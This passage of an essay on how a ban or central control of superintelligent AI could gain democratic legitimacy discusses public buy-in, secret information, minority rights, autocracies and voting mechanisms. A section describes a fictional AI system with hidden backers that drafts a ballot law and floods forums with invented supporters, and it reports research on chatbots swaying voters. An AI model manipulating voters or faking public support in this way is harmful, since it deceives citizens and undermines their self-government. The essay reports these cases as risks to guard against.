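The Statement on Superintelligence, the 2025 call for a ban, would not lift the ban without "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify whose support counts, how strong it must be or how to measure it. Polls would be the easiest measure, but their results depend partly on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls in which the share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The five conditions above would define "strong public buy-in" more precisely.

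### How to inform people about secret work

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recognizes that some information is too dangerous to show even to an assembly, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon might itself help someone make one.

American courts have a method for handling classified evidence. Under a 1980 law, a judge in a criminal trial can let prosecutors replace such evidence with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If he can't, and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges. A similar rule for AI would let an independent panel with security clearance check the government's summary for voters. If the panel found that the summary left out something voters needed to know, the vote would not go ahead and the project would get no new powers. This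 would give the government a reason to disclose as much as it safely could.

An assembly could also do some of its work before there is anything secret to protect. The same essay suggests that members could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials obeyed them.

### How AI could distort the vote

The political scientist David Altman gives a fictional example in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). In 2029 an AI system with secret backers drafts a law on mass deportation for a European country, organizes the signature drive to put it on the ballot, and fills online forums with invented supporters who argue in local dialects. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Everyone followed the legal procedure, but it isn't clear whose will the result expresses.

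There is some evidence that chatbots can sway voters. Before the 2024 American election, the psychologist David Rand and his colleagues had people talk to chatbots that argued for one of the candidates. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. The effect would probably be smaller in real campaigns, where people can ignore a chatbot. But a referendum on AI control could be close enough for a small effect to matter, and the companies or the government project would have both the best chatbots and the most to gain.

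Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. A two-thirds requirement would also help, because it makes a majority in favour much harder to manufacture, though it makes one easier to block. So would requiring parliament to pass the measure twice with a general election in between, as Sweden generally does for constitutional amendments, because anyone who misled the public would have to keep misleading it for months or years. Holding the vote soon would also be safer, since chatbots are likely to become more persuasive.

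### Countries whose people can't vote freely

Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. A treaty that required ratification by two-thirds of those 179 countries would need at least 32 autocracies to join, even if every democracy did. Stopping dangerous training on their territory requires their governments' signatures, but a dictator's signature doesn't show that his subjects agree.

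One response is to count only democracies, as Forethought more or less does, but that would leave out billions of people because their governments already treat them badly. Another is to count every government's signature, even if its people had no say. It seems better to treat people living under dictatorships as not having answered, so that neither a dictator's consent nor his refusal would count as theirs. The project could then claim authority over the people who gave it. It would owe the rest a promise not to rule them, a share of the benefits, and a place in the decision if they became free to join it. Assemblies could include some of these people, chosen by lot, although a government that punishes dissent could frighten them into giving approved answers.

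### What a minority that refuses is owed

If two-thirds of American adults approved central control of AI, nearly 90 million would have refused it. They can't each have a veto, because requiring unanimity would leave AI in the hands of competing companies, an arrangement nobody agreed to either. But the people who refused are owed more than an assurance that their votes were counted.

A voter who opposed the project should be able to change the result, which requires free elections, access to the evidence and a date on which the project's powers lapse. She should also have some protection that the majority can't vote away, such as a rule that the project's systems may not police or monitor citizens. People who opposed the project could choose some of the members of its oversight board, since they have the best reason to look for abuses. And she should face no more danger from the project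 than the people who voted for it.

If a country refuses, other countries may still stop it from training a system that could kill their people, for the same reason they may stop a neighbour from poisoning a shared river. That doesn't entitle them to govern it or to use its refusal as an excuse for cutting it off from medicine.

### Combining the mechanisms

None of the mechanisms meets all five conditions, so the most promising approach is to use several in order. Congress could halt the most dangerous training for a fixed period, ideally while other governments did the same. During the halt, assemblies in several countries could examine a draft charter, negotiators could turn it into a treaty with an expiry date, and national parliaments or voters could accept or reject it. Ireland's abortion referendum came about a year and a half after its assembly first met, and the Non-Proliferation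 Treaty took almost five years. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, only the halt could be ready.

| Mechanism | Do the people affected take part? | Are they informed? | Can they refuse? | Is the grant limited and reversible? | Is it quick enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law passed by a large majority | Citizens of one country | Only if Congress holds open hearings | Yes | Yes, if it expires | Days to months |
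| Constitutional amendment | Citizens of one country | Usually, after a long debate | Yes, and a small minority can block it | Hard to reverse | Usually years |
| National referendum | Citizens of one country | Only if they see the terms | Yes | Only if there is a later vote | Months |
| Treaty with national ratification | Potentially most countries | Yes, if parliaments debate it | Yes for strong countries, less so for weak ones | Yes, if it expires while members still have leverage | Years |
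| Security Council resolution | 15 governments | Poorly | Effectively only the five with vetoes | Only with an expiry date | Days to weeks |
| Citizens' assembly | A small sample, possibly worldwide | Better than any other group here | Only if a binding vote follows | It grants no power by itself | Months |
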